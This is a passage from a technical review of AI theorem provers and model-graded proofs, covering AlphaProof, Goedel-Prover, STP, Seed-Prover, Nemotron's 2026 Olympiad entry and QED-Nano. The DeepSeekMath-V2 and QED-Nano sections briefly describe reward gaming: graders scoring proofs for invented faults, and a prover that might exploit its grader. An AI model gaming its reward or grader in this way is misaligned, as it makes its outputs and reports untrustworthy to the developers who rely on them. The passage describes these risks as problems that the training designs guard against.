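The largest budget in the table uses 360,000 times as much computing power per problem as the smallest. Scores rose by 25 points on Formal-IMO and 28 on the Putnam test, or about 5 points for every tenfold increase in computing power. Four budgets across two different methods are too few to fit a scaling law. If this rate held, solving the rest of Formal-IMO would take about nine more tenfold increases, but the 2021 forecast for the MATH benchmark extrapolated from one method in the same way and was wrong.

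Training on variants took 500 TPU-days per problem, or about 129,000 TPU-days for the 258 Olympiad problems, more than the whole main reinforcement learning phase. Later Lean systems improved quickly on harder or newer problems. Harmonic's *Aristotle* (2025) reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad, and *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two systems that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition.

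### Fields without a large stock of problems

Yang and colleagues left open whether AlphaProof's method could work in fields where people have written few problems. AlphaProof's results offer some evidence, because they differ widely by subject even within competition mathematics.

| Subject | Olympiad problems translated correctly | Solved with 2 TPU-minutes | Solved with 12 TPU-hours | Solved with 500 TPU-days |
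|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 81.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 72.6% |
| Number theory | 76.9% | 38.6% | 61.3% | 75.7% |
| Combinatorics | 33.3% | 11.2% | 13.5% | 20.3% |

AlphaProof did badly in combinatorics, the subject that the translator handled worst. Poor translation may have left it with fewer useful combinatorics problems to learn from, but combinatorics proofs may also be harder to write in Lean. Results from three subjects aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

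The fifth problem of the 2024 Olympiad shows how hard the translation can be. A snail has to cross a grid with hidden monsters, and contestants must find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees success. A student understands at once what a strategy for the snail is, but in Lean someone has to define an attempt, what the snail knows after each one, and a strategy as a rule that turns this knowledge into the next attempt. DeepMind's experts failed to translate the problem on the first day.

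Research mathematics raises this difficulty constantly, because new papers introduce new definitions. Hubert and colleagues note that competition problems use a fixed, known set of concepts. Moving to research would mean building theory as well as solving problems, and they leave open how their test-time training would carry over. They add that nobody yet knows how to give an AI system a sense of which mathematics is interesting.

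In one respect, research mathematics seems to offer more training material for AlphaProof than for fine-tuning. AlphaProof doesn't need solutions, so it could train even on the unsolved problems in ResearchMath-14K. At 80 translations each, the collection's 14,056 problems would yield about 1.1 million formal statements. Theorems in published papers could add far more, since a theorem without its proof can serve as a problem.

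A large share of these theorems would still be unusable because they involve concepts that Lean's library does not define. Someone would have to write those definitions first, and an error in one would spoil every statement that uses it. Many of the theorems would also be too hard for AlphaProof to prove or disprove even occasionally, so it would learn nothing from them. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes a test built from research-level Lean projects, on which AI provers and translators did poorly.

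Training on variants partly avoids the shortage, since a single target yields hundreds of thousands of problems. But AlphaProof had already trained on a million human problems before each of these runs, and Hubert and colleagues did not test a version without that training. The alternative for fields with few problems is to have models propose new statements, as several open Lean provers already do during their main training.

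## Open Lean provers that generate their own problems

AlphaProof learned from problems that a model had translated into Lean. Several other teams have trained smaller provers in a similar way and published enough about their data to show where useful proofs run out.

### Eight million proofs from school problems

In *DeepSeek-Prover*, Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe a prover trained on problems from school and undergraduate exercises, exams and competitions. They collected 869,659 of these from websites. They started from the pretrained version of DeepSeekMath and taught it to translate problems into Lean by fine-tuning it on theorem statements from mathlib, paired with ordinary-language versions that GPT-4 had written.

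Many of the translations were poor. Some were too easy to teach a prover much, so the researchers had the model rate each statement on a five-grade scale and dropped the two lowest grades. Others had impossible assumptions. One assumed that z² = −1 for every complex number z, which is false when z is 0. To catch these, the researchers had the model try to prove "False" from each statement's assumptions and discarded the statement if it succeeded.

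This left 712,073 statements, at least a fifth of them still incorrect. The model therefore tried to prove each statement and its negation at the same time and stopped when it proved either one. Xin and colleagues trained the model on both kinds of proof, then used the improved model to translate and prove again. They ended up with about 8 million formal statements with proofs, around nine for each original problem.

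They tested the prover on miniF2F, a set of formal competition problems split into 244 for validation and 244 for testing. With 128 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 27.5 per cent of the test problems. Fine-tuning on mathlib raised this to 31.2 per cent, and fine-tuning on translated problems raised it to 42.6 per cent. The translated data contained 13 times as many tokens as the mathlib data, so its size may explain much of the difference. The model also did better when trained on highly rated data, solving 42.6 per cent, compared with 38.1 per cent when trained on the same amount of poorly rated data.

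Xin and colleagues also trained the model on different amounts of the data:

| Proofs used in training | Validation half | Test half |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.0% | 24.2% |
| 10,000 | 32.8% | 32.0% |
| 100,000 | 36.1% | 37.7% |
| 1 million | 39.3% | 38.1% |
| 8.1 million | 42.6% | 40.2% |

Over both halves together, the first tenfold increase in data added about 9 percentage points, and later tenfold increases added about 3 points each. At that rate, another 10 points would take more than 1,000 times as many proofs. Repeating the whole loop for four more rounds raised the test score from 34.0 to 46.3 per cent, but the last round added only 1.2 points, or three problems.

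### Why each round finds fewer proofs

*Goedel-Prover* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of expert iteration round by round. In this method, a model attempts problems and trains on the proofs that pass the checker. The team translated the NuminaMath problems and 68,000 others into 1.64 million Lean statements, and added 140,000 from Lean Workbook, a public set of translated forum problems. In each round, the current prover attempted every statement 16 times. The team kept one proof of each solved statement and trained the next prover on all the proofs collected so far.

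They released the translated statements to the prover in batches:

| Round | Translated statements available | Proved in total | Newly proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140,000 (new batch) | 72,400 | 72,400 |
| 2 | 270,000 (new batch) | 128,700 | 56,300 |
| 3 | 270,000 | 161,200 | 32,500 |
| 4 | 882,000 (new batch) | 425,800 | 264,600 |
| 5 | 882,000 | 436,500 | 10,700 |
| 6 | 882,000 | 443,200 | 6,700 |
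| 7 | 1.64 million (new batch) | 887,700 | 444,500 |
| 8 | 1.64 million | 915,700 | 28,000 |
| 9 | 1.64 million | 928,200 | 12,500 |

About 90 per cent of the proofs came in the four rounds with a new batch of statements. A new batch contains many that the current prover can already prove, whereas an old one contains only those that earlier provers failed on. The slowdown is clearest in Lean Workbook, which stayed the same throughout. The number of proved statements in it rose from 20,600 to 30,300 over the nine rounds, but the last round added only about 600.

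Simple arithmetic explains the slowdown. If a prover has a solve rate of p on a statement, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. Suppose a developer has 100,000 unproved statements and makes 16 attempts at each, or 1.6 million attempts in all:

| Solve rate | Chance of at least one proof in 16 attempts | Statements proved out of 100,000 | Average attempts needed for one proof |
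|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99% | 99,000 | 4 |
| 1% | 15% | 14,900 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 160 | 10,000 |

At a solve rate of 0.01 per cent, doubling the number of attempts doubles the compute and yields only another 160 proofs. A few hundred examples barely change a model that has already trained on hundreds of thousands, so its solve rate in the next round is almost the same.

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) reports a very low success rate for a prover using Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean. At one point in training, the prover made 2.5 million attempts at the 79,000 statements it had not yet proved, and 131 attempts succeeded, or about one in 19,000.

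Dong and Ma picked 20 unproved Lean Workbook statements at random and found that 13 were unprovable, for example because an assumption was missing. From this sample, they estimated that a perfect prover would solve between 39 and 69 per cent of the collection.

### A model that poses its own problems

Dong and Ma addressed data scarcity with their Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), which uses one language model in two roles. The conjecturer invents new statements, and the prover tries to prove them.

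To prepare the model for conjecturing, Dong and Ma searched mathlib for pairs of theorems in the same file whose proofs use the same lemma. They then fine-tuned the model to write the later theorem when given the lemma, the earlier theorem and its proof. Each round of self-play has four steps:

1. The conjecturer receives a theorem that the prover has already proved, along with a lemma from the proof, and writes a related statement.
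2. The prover makes 32 attempts at each conjecture and at each unproved statement in the original collection, dividing its effort about equally between the two groups.
3. The conjecturer trains on conjectures that the prover solved at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts. The proof must also use the given lemma.
4. The prover trains on its correct proofs, except those of statements it solved at least half the time.

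The conjecturer learns from statements that the prover can barely prove, so its conjectures should get harder as the prover improves. In one example, the conjecturer was given the theorem that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² when x is between 0 and 1, and it proposed that (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every positive whole number n. The new statement is harder, but it can be proved in a similar way, by multiplying out the left side and using the fact that x is not negative.

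Rewarding difficulty alone can produce needlessly complicated statements, so Dong and Ma removed the 20% of conjectures whose proofs were shortest relative to their statements. They also found that the conjecturer drifted towards algebraic manipulation, even when it started from number theory, because Lean Workbook has many inequalities. To counter this, they gave more weight to conjectures that resembled the statements still unproved. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) nevertheless lists this narrowing of topics among STP's weaknesses, along with unstable training.

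Over 48 rounds in Lean, STP wrote 3.6 million conjectures and attempted 241 million proofs. It proved 28.5 per cent of Lean Workbook with duplicates removed, compared with 13.2 per cent for the best earlier system trained by expert iteration. That system used a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conjecturing. Dong and Ma also ran expert iteration with the same number of attempts per round, and it fell well behind STP, probably because STP's proof attempts succeeded more often. When only one in 19,000 attempts at old statements succeeded, the prover found proofs for at least 47 per cent of the new conjectures.

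The conjectures also helped on other tests. Dong and Ma retrained the final model with and without the proofs of conjectures. Including these proofs raised its score from 58.3 to 61.2 per cent on miniF2F and from 17.4 to 19.5 per cent on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook exercises.

STP and Goedel-Prover made up for missing data in different ways and got similar results. With 3,200 attempts per problem on miniF2F, Goedel-Prover solved 62.7 per cent after training on proofs for more than 900,000 translated problems. STP solved 61.1 per cent after training on Lean Workbook's 89,000 distinct statements and its own conjectures, and 65.0 per cent when it also trained on the validation problems. But STP started from a model that DeepSeek had trained on a large private collection of proofs, so it still relied partly on translated problems.

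### When few problems lie between easy and impossible

Conjecturing works only if there are statements slightly harder than those the prover can already solve. *The Two-Hump Problem* (Fagan, Tarquini and colleagues, 2026) studies the Andrews–Curtis conjecture, a 1965 conjecture in group theory, where such problems are rare.

The conjecture concerns pairs of strings made from the symbols x and y and their inverses. Setting both strings equal to 1 sometimes forces x and y to equal 1. This happens with xy and y, because if y = 1 and xy = 1, then x = 1. The conjecture claims that every such pair can be reduced to x and y with three kinds of moves: inverting a string, multiplying one string by the other, and placing a word before a string and the word's inverse after it. For xy and y, a solver can invert y, multiply xy by the result to get x, and then invert y⁻¹ back to y.

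Fagan and colleagues ran a search program on a standard benchmark of 1,190 pairs. It solved 604 by examining at most 10,000 positions for each pair. Raising the limit to 1 million positions solved only 36 more, and raising it to 10 million solved no others, which left 550 unsolved. A learning system therefore had hundreds of easy problems, hundreds of apparently impossible ones and very few in between.

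Generating more problems at random did not fill the gap. Applying random moves to x and y, like scrambling a Rubik's cube, gives pairs that a program can easily solve by shortening the strings. Scrambling a known hard pair gives problems that the program merely reduces back to that pair.

A better method was to rewrite solved pairs by substituting symbols, such as replacing every x with xy. The old solution still works with a few extra steps, but it often passes through much longer strings, which a program that prioritizes short strings will miss. The team combined these substitutions with a game between a model that generates problems and one that solves them, and produced 1.1 million hard but solvable pairs.

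Fagan and colleagues solved more than 100 benchmark pairs that earlier methods had not, probably in large part because of their choice of moves. They combined many small moves into one, which made the search program about 1,600 times more efficient.

Provers can also learn from failed attempts. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, rewarded individual tactics as well as complete proofs. For example, a model proving "p and q and p", a theorem from Lean's tutorial, might correctly split the "and" but then offer a proof of q where Lean expects a proof of p. Ordinary RL gives the whole attempt no reward. Kim and Yun's method scores the correct first tactic differently from the incorrect second one, and treats everything after the first error as wrong because it builds on an invalid step. The method can therefore distinguish good steps from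 bad ones even when every attempt at a problem fails.

Kim and Yun saw only small gains when they applied the method to STP's model. The model's score on miniF2F with 64 attempts per problem rose from 56.7 to 59.2 per cent, while its ProofNet score stayed at about 19 per cent. One limitation is that Lean checks only whether a step is valid, so it accepts a tactic that swaps the two sides of an equation even if this brings the proof no closer to completion.

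### What makes a generated statement worth proving

Producing true statements in bulk is easy, and their number is a poor measure of their value. *Alchemy* (Wu, Lu et al., 2025) expanded mathlib from 110,657 theorems to more than 6.3 million without using a language model. A program replaced parts of each theorem with conditions that are equivalent to them or imply them. For example, in a theorem about two numbers a and b with no common factor, the program replaced that condition with "a × c leaves remainder 1 when divided by b", which implies it.

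Each new theorem has almost the same proof as the original, with an extra step to recover the old condition. Training on the expanded library, which had 57 times as many theorems as the original, improved a model's score by only 4.7 percentage points on held-out mathlib theorems and 2.5 points on miniF2F.

STP's results suggest that difficulty matters more. Lin and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty by applying RL to Goedel-Prover on sets of statements with different solve rates. The model scored highest on miniF2F, at 60.4 per cent, after training on statements that Goedel-Prover had solved at least once but no more than half the time. Including easier statements lowered the score to about 59 per cent, and restricting the set to solve rates of at most a quarter lowered it to 58.2 per cent. These differences amount to only a few problems, and the sets also varied in size.

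How useful a statement is for training also depends on what the prover is for. When Lin and colleagues added mathlib's proofs to the training data, Goedel-Prover's score on ProofNet rose from 13.3 to 15.6 per cent, but its score on miniF2F fell from 56.6 to 54.1 per cent. Contest problems need long arguments about familiar objects, whereas mathlib's theorems mostly involve short manipulations of advanced concepts. A prover that practises on variations of contest problems may therefore learn little that is useful in research.

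Automatic checks can also pass a worthless statement. Lin and colleagues give two Lean versions of a problem, which is to prove that a = 0 if a certain function containing a is even. Their prover solved one version in 14 of 16 attempts and the other in none, a difference they attribute to style. But the unsolved version introduces a only after the formula that uses it, so its conclusion seems to be about a different number, which could have any value. If so, the statement is false, yet it passed both Lean's grammar check and a model's comparison with the original problem.

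None of these filters measures whether a statement is mathematically interesting. One of STP's last conjectures is that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. The remainder is always 0, so no textbook would include the weaker claim. Dong and Ma still thought training on it might help the model connect techniques from algebra and number theory.

### From competition problems to graduate mathematics

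Later provers improved quickly. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a prover that reasons at length before writing a proof and uses Lean's error messages to correct it. When part of a proof fails, it isolates the unsolved goal, proves it separately and puts the result back. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 88.1 per cent of miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem, compared with 57.6 per cent for the first Goedel-Prover. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports 86.1 per cent for a model with only 4 billion parameters.

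*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), from ByteDance, went well beyond high-school problems. Its prover builds a proof one lemma at a time, and can search mathlib and run Python programs. ByteDance trained it with RL on public collections of problems and on its own Lean versions of textbooks, including some from the Graduate Texts in Mathematics series. The team removed problems that the prover already solved reliably or could not solve at all. During training, its success rate on the remaining problems rose from about 50 to nearly 90 per cent.

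The full system adds two more models. One writes a proof in ordinary language, and the other turns it into a Lean outline with at least three lemmas. The prover then tries to prove or disprove each lemma, and the system breaks any that remain unresolved into smaller ones. The number of problems solved rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of computing power.

PutnamBench, a collection of formal problems from the Putnam competition that has grown, shows how fast the field moved. FATE-H contains 100 algebra problems at about the level of graduate courses, and FATE-X contains 100 at about the level of doctoral qualifying exams or beyond.

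| System | PutnamBench | FATE-H | FATE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover (early 2025) | 7 of 644 | | |
| STP (early 2025) | 8 of 644 | | |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 64 attempts | 86 of 660 | 2% | 0% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, prover alone | 359 of 660 | 57% | 10% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, full system | 580 of 660 | 80% | 33% |

According to *Numina Fuse* (2026), five systems had reported proofs of all 672 PutnamBench problems by the end of September 2026. At least one of them uses DeepSeek V4, a general-purpose model. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) describes a program that directs Claude Opus 4.7, also a general-purpose model, with its default settings. The program solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, one more than Seed-Prover 1.5, and 10 of 23 on a harder test called FormalQualBench. Claude's training data is not public, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of this skill came from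 machine-generated problems.

There is little evidence that generated problems can take a prover beyond its starting library. Many of STP's conjectures are new, but they all use concepts that Lean's library already defines. An earlier system, Minimo, started from scratch, but Dong and Ma point out that it worked in a simplified formal setting with a limited number of possible steps and trained for only five rounds.

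*Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) comes closer to research. It presents a loop that alternates between writing conjectures and proving them in Lean. The loop rediscovered a research-level theorem, though the researchers acknowledge that the statements they highlight were relatively natural to conjecture. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) examines mathematically when such loops can expand the set of theorems a prover can prove.

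Seed-Prover 1.5 reached graduate level with the help of human-written textbook theorems, so its success isn't evidence that a model can reach that level by inventing its own problems. ByteDance attributes the system's failures on harder problems to the complexity of those problems and to gaps in mathlib. The system also proved formal versions of 15 problems by Paul Erdős, but ByteDance describes these as relatively simple.

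ByteDance also identifies an obstacle that generating more problems would not remove. Competition organisers choose problems that contestants can solve without having read particular papers, whereas research usually advances by combining ideas from many papers. A prover would need to find the right papers, build an argument on their results, and translate both the papers and the argument into Lean.

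## Natural-language proofs graded by models: Nemotron at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad

A prover that writes in ordinary language needs no Lean definitions or translations, but its developers need another way to check its proofs. In July 2025, models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six IMO problems in ordinary language, and GDN Online reported that no AI system had reached the gold-medal threshold before. Google had its proofs officially graded (Google DeepMind, 2025), while OpenAI did not officially enter. Neither company disclosed much about how it trained its model.

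*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's entry for the 2026 contest, a system built on Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open general-purpose model with 550 billion parameters. The system scored 30 of 42 points, one more than the gold threshold, without a formal checker, external tools or internet access. The specialist training used fewer than 16,000 problems, and models wrote and graded the proofs.

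### Grading the grader

Nvidia took much of its method from DeepSeek. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, observed that models trained only to get the right final answer often accept proofs with obvious flaws. They therefore trained a model to grade proofs before training one to write them. They collected 17,503 contest problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. Complete, rigorous proofs scored 1, sound proofs with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and fatally flawed proofs scored 0.

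The grader reads a problem and a proof without seeing a reference solution, lists the faults it finds, and scores the proof. Its reward is 1 minus the gap between its score and the mathematician's. For example, if the mathematician gave 0 and the grader gave 0.5, the reward is 0.5.

A grader can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score for an invented reason. For example, a proof might divide by a quantity that could be zero, and the grader might score it 0 because it objects to a different step that is valid. To prevent this, mathematicians rated a set of the grader's analyses, and DeepSeek used the ratings to train a meta-grader that checks whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. DeepSeek then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-grader's rating, so a grader that invents a fault earns little or nothing. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96 while the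 scores stayed as accurate as before, but the ratings are weak evidence of improvement because the meta-grader produced them.

The prover writes a proof and then an assessment of its own proof. Its reward combines the two:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × rating of its assessment

The accuracy term is again 1 minus the gap, here between the prover's own score and the grader's. If the meta-grader gives the assessment full marks, the reward works out like this:

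| Grader's score for the proof | Prover's score for the proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A prover that has failed therefore does better by reporting the failure. Its best strategy is to find and fix as many faults as it can before giving a final answer.

As the prover improved, its mistakes became subtler and the mathematicians needed longer to find them. DeepSeek automated their work by having the grader analyse each new proof many times and the meta-grader vote on every analysis that reported a fault. If enough of the harshest analyses held up, the proof got their score, and if no reported fault held up, it got 1. This procedure replaced the mathematicians in the last two rounds of training. Mathematicians marked the finished model's proofs and found that it had solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems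 and scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

### From 15,818 problems to 414,890 examples

Nvidia also began with proof problems from Art of Problem Solving and picked out the difficult ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer DeepSeek model, wrote several proofs of each. If none seemed fully correct, it made up to three rounds of repairs, using its earlier attempts and a grader's comments. In other examples, a model grades a proof or checks a grader's verdict. After filtering, Nvidia had 414,890 training examples from 15,818 problems.

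| Type of example | Number | Share | Average per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 58,543 | 14% | 3.7 |
| Repairs of earlier proofs | 67,971 | 16% | 4.3 |
| Verdicts on proofs | 236,360 | 57% | 14.9 |
| Checks on verdicts | 52,016 | 13% | 3.3 |
| All | 414,890 | 100% | 26.2 |

About 70 per cent of the examples teach the model to judge proofs, and only 14 per cent show a first attempt at a proof. A failed proof is useful because one model can grade it and another can repair it. The filters removed proofs that were incomplete or badly formatted, but the researchers mention no filter for incorrect ones.

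The examples are also very long, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro could use up to 400,000 tokens on a single proof. Nvidia packed them into sequences of up to 425,984 tokens and trained on 64 sequences per step, so one pass through the data took about 1,600 steps. If every sequence was full, the training set held about 44 billion tokens. That would be more than the mathematical text Google added for Minerva, and about three times the estimated length of all the mathematics papers on arXiv. People wrote only the problem statements, which probably total a few million tokens.

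### Reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems

Nvidia used reinforcement learning to train a second specialist from the original Nemotron model. To choose the training problems, the team had Nemotron attempt each candidate four times and kept the 9,597 that it solved on one, two or three of those attempts. A DeepSeek model graded the attempts. ByteDance had filtered the training problems for Seed-Prover 1.5 in a similar way.

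Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 128 problems, or 2,048 attempts in total. One pass through the problems takes only 75 steps but produces about 154,000 graded attempts. A second pass still adds new training data, because the model writes new proofs each time.

Moshkov and colleagues largely followed DeepSeek's reward design but dropped the reward for self-assessment, so that only the proof's score counted. Scores rose quickly during training, both on the training problems and on 133 separate proof problems that GPT-5.5 graded.

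### The search during the contest

For the contest, Nvidia combined the original model, the fine-tuned version and the RL version. The system worked on each problem in a loop:

1. **Generate.** Each version writes 128 proofs, 16 from each of eight prompts. The prompts suggest different approaches, such as proving small lemmas first or looking for counterexamples.
2. **Verify.** The fine-tuned and RL versions each grade every proof eight times. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 verdicts give it full marks.
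3. **Refine.** If no proof passes, the system takes up to 16 of the best and sends each to all three versions with up to eight critiques. This produces 192 revised proofs, which go back to step 2.

The loop runs for at most eight rounds. Each version can contribute one accepted proof, and the system chooses among these using 48 further gradings on the Olympiad's scale of 0 to 7. If no proof has passed, the system submits the proof with the best scores.

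| Problem | Official points | Tokens until submitted proof | GPU-hours until submitted proof | GPU-hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5.6 million | 12 | 459 |
| 2 | 7 | 227 million | 479 | 670 |
| 3 | 1 | 106 million | 241 | 1,388 |
| 4 | 7 | 20 million | 43 | 487 |
| 5 | 7 | 36 million | 77 | 534 |
| 6 | 1 | 312 million | 613 | 1,246 |
| All | 30 | 707 million | 1,464 | 4,785 |

A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. The full run generated 2.31 billion tokens. The system produced each of its six submitted proofs within 100 minutes of the start of the relevant 4.5-hour session. Nvidia let the search continue after the contest, and after nearly eight and a half hours it produced a better proof for Problem 6, which independent mathematicians gave 4 points. The proof for Problem 3 did not improve.

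Stronger models did better than Nemotron on the same problems. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored all 42 points. In the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), Claude Fable 5 completed all six problems, but four weaker models failed to solve Problem 3 in any of their 18 runs. Nemotron's score is therefore most useful as evidence about a training method that outsiders can inspect.

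### Why the system mixed models and graded strictly

To test their design choices, Moshkov and colleagues used 30 problems worth a total of 210 points. An Olympiad author and his collaborators had written 20 of them for a new benchmark. An independent jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the proofs. The round 1 column below counts only proofs that the system had accepted by then, and the last column also counts its best guess for every other problem.

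| System | Score after round 1 | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model alone | 34 | 162 |
| Fine-tuned version alone | 70 | 165 |
| RL version alone | 47 | 180 |
| All three | 91 | 188 |

The combined system used more computing power than the single models, so the researchers also compared first-round attempts that used similar amounts. With 128 attempts per problem, the RL version scored 135 points. Doubling the attempts to 256 raised the score only to 139. Adding 64 attempts from the fine-tuned version instead, which used about as many tokens as the doubling, raised it to 159.

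The gain came from problems that only one version solved. When both versions made 128 attempts, the system accepted proofs for 18 problems. Seven of these came only from the RL version and five only from the fine-tuned version. Doubling the RL version's attempts added just one of those five. Extra computing power thus helped much more when Nvidia used it to run a differently trained model than when it gave the RL version more attempts.

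The team also measured how often each set of graders erred on 300 difficult proofs, treating the jury's verdict as the truth:

| Graders and number of full marks required | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| RL version, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned version, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| RL and fine-tuned, 16 of 16 (contest rule) | 1.1% | 81.3% |
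| RL and fine-tuned, 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| RL and fine-tuned, 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The contest rule rejected four out of five correct proofs. That would be far too many for an examiner, but in this search, rejecting a correct proof usually does less harm than accepting a wrong one. Accepting a wrong proof ends the search for that problem, whereas a rejected correct proof usually stays near the top of the list, where the system can refine it or submit it at the end.

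In one experiment, the team used 3 gradings per proof instead of 64 to choose which first-round proofs to refine. For 44 per cent of the problems they examined, this discarded the proof that the full system had later refined into an accepted one. Human reviewers found 13 of 14 such accepted proofs fully correct.

### What a small model gains

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, applied a similar training method to a model with 4 billion parameters. They assembled about 5,000 Olympiad-style problems and fine-tuned the model on 7,500 proofs that DeepSeekMath-V2, a model with 685 billion parameters, had written for 4,300 of them. They kept wrong proofs because they thought these might still teach the model how to write a proof.

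For the RL stage, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem. One scheme gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it eventually repeats. A smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, then marked each attempt from 0 to 7. Unlike pass-or-fail grading, partial marks distinguish failed attempts that made progress from those that made none. The team removed problems that the starting model solved at least 70 per cent of the time or never solved.

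| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model (4 billion parameters) | 20.4% | 19.5% |
| After fine-tuning | 39.5% | 33.3% |
| After RL (QED-Nano) | 40.0% | 44.9% |
| QED-Nano with repeated attempts and summaries | 56.9% | 62.6% |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 (685 billion parameters) | 57.9% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.7% | 66.7% |

Fine-tuning accounted for most of the training gain on both proof tests. RL added almost 12 points on ProofBench but almost nothing on IMO-ProofBench. The largest later gain came from test-time compute, where QED-Nano writes several proofs in parallel, summarises them and tries again. This raised its token use 22-fold, from 94,000 to about 2 million per problem.

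Gemini 3 Pro wrote the marking schemes for training and also graded these tests. A model trained on Gemini's schemes might learn to exploit Gemini's grading, so Qu and colleagues had an experienced evaluator read a sample of the proofs. The evaluator agreed with Gemini on most of them and found no clear sign of this. The one large disagreement was over a long calculation for a 2025 IMO problem, which Gemini had credited despite an algebraic error and several gaps.

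### Errors that graders share

Nemotron's graders made a similar mistake during the contest, though strict grading limited its effect. Their final estimate of the system's score was about 32 points, two above the official result. The excess came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave each proof 1 point. The independent jury later made almost the same overestimate, even though its three models came from other companies. The search on both problems ran until time was up, so Nemotron's own graders seem not to have unanimously approved either proof.

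Repeated grading helps only if the graders make different mistakes. If each of 16 graders independently had a 50 per cent chance of missing a certain error, all of them would miss it about once in 65,000 cases. But one of the 25 proofs the system accepted on the 30 test problems was completely wrong. It relied on an invalid claim about swapping columns, and a counterexample refuted its answer. All three versions of Nemotron graded it eight times each, and it received full marks all 24 times.

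Human graders also disagree with one another. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made 48 test cases by planting subtle errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts grading them from 0 to 7 gave the same grade only 58 per cent of the time, though they were within one point in 85 per cent of cases. On an agreement scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and large gaps count much more than small ones, the experts reached 0.76. None of the 20 models tested matched that. Because the study used only six problems and artificial errors, it is better evidence of what kinds of mistakes graders miss than of how often they miss them in practice.

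Borderline proofs cause many of the disagreements between model and human graders. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examines a rule that passes a proof only if it passes all three model gradings. On 1,000 proofs, the rule disagreed with a human grader 121 times, passing 45 that the human had failed and failing 76 that the human had passed. Of the 45 proofs that only the rule passed, 32 had received 4 or 5 points from the human, which the models could not give because they had to choose among 0, 1, 6 and 7. When GPT-5.5 regraded 25 of the 45 without seeing any earlier marks, it agreed with the human on 15 and with the model graders on 10.

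Model graders tend to assume that the statement is true, which is a more serious problem for research. *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes an abstract algebra question that asks for a proof of a false statement. Some models gave proofs that relied on the false claim that polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain, where each ideal has a single generator. No single polynomial generates the ideal that x and y generate together. Human graders gave these proofs 0, but nearly every leading model gave them 0.9 or 1.0 out of 1. Olympiad organisers check that their statements are true before the contest, but a mathematician working on a conjecture does not know whether it is true. AlphaProof's developers could safely train it on false statements because Lean accepts no proof of them.

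### How much data lies behind the few problems

The 15,818 problems came at the end of a great deal of training. On the 30 test problems, the original Nemotron model scored 162 of 210 points by itself, compared with 165 for the fine-tuned version and 180 for the RL version. The specialist training improved the first attempts much more than the final results, so the model had most of its ability before that training began.

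The proofs in the training set also came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose own training data is not public. QED-Nano learned from a model about 170 times its size. These two projects show that proof-writing skill can be transferred from one model to another using few math problems, but they can't show how much human mathematics the first model needed to acquire that skill.

DeepSeekMath-V2 is better evidence that a model can improve without a stronger teacher. DeepSeek used one of its earlier models to write the first proofs, then trained the prover on attempts that its own grader scored. Mathematicians supplied initial scores but no solutions. However, the starting model had already trained on a large general corpus, and every test used competition problems.

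ResearchMath-14K already has nearly as many research problems as Nvidia used, so the difficulty lies in solving them and grading the solutions. At the success rate of about 4 per cent that Son and colleagues measured for two open models, a model given four tries at each problem would solve at most about 15 per cent of the collection, or some 2,100 problems. A stronger model would solve more, but its developers would have to rely on model graders to identify the correct solutions.

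## Scaling laws measured for reinforcement learning

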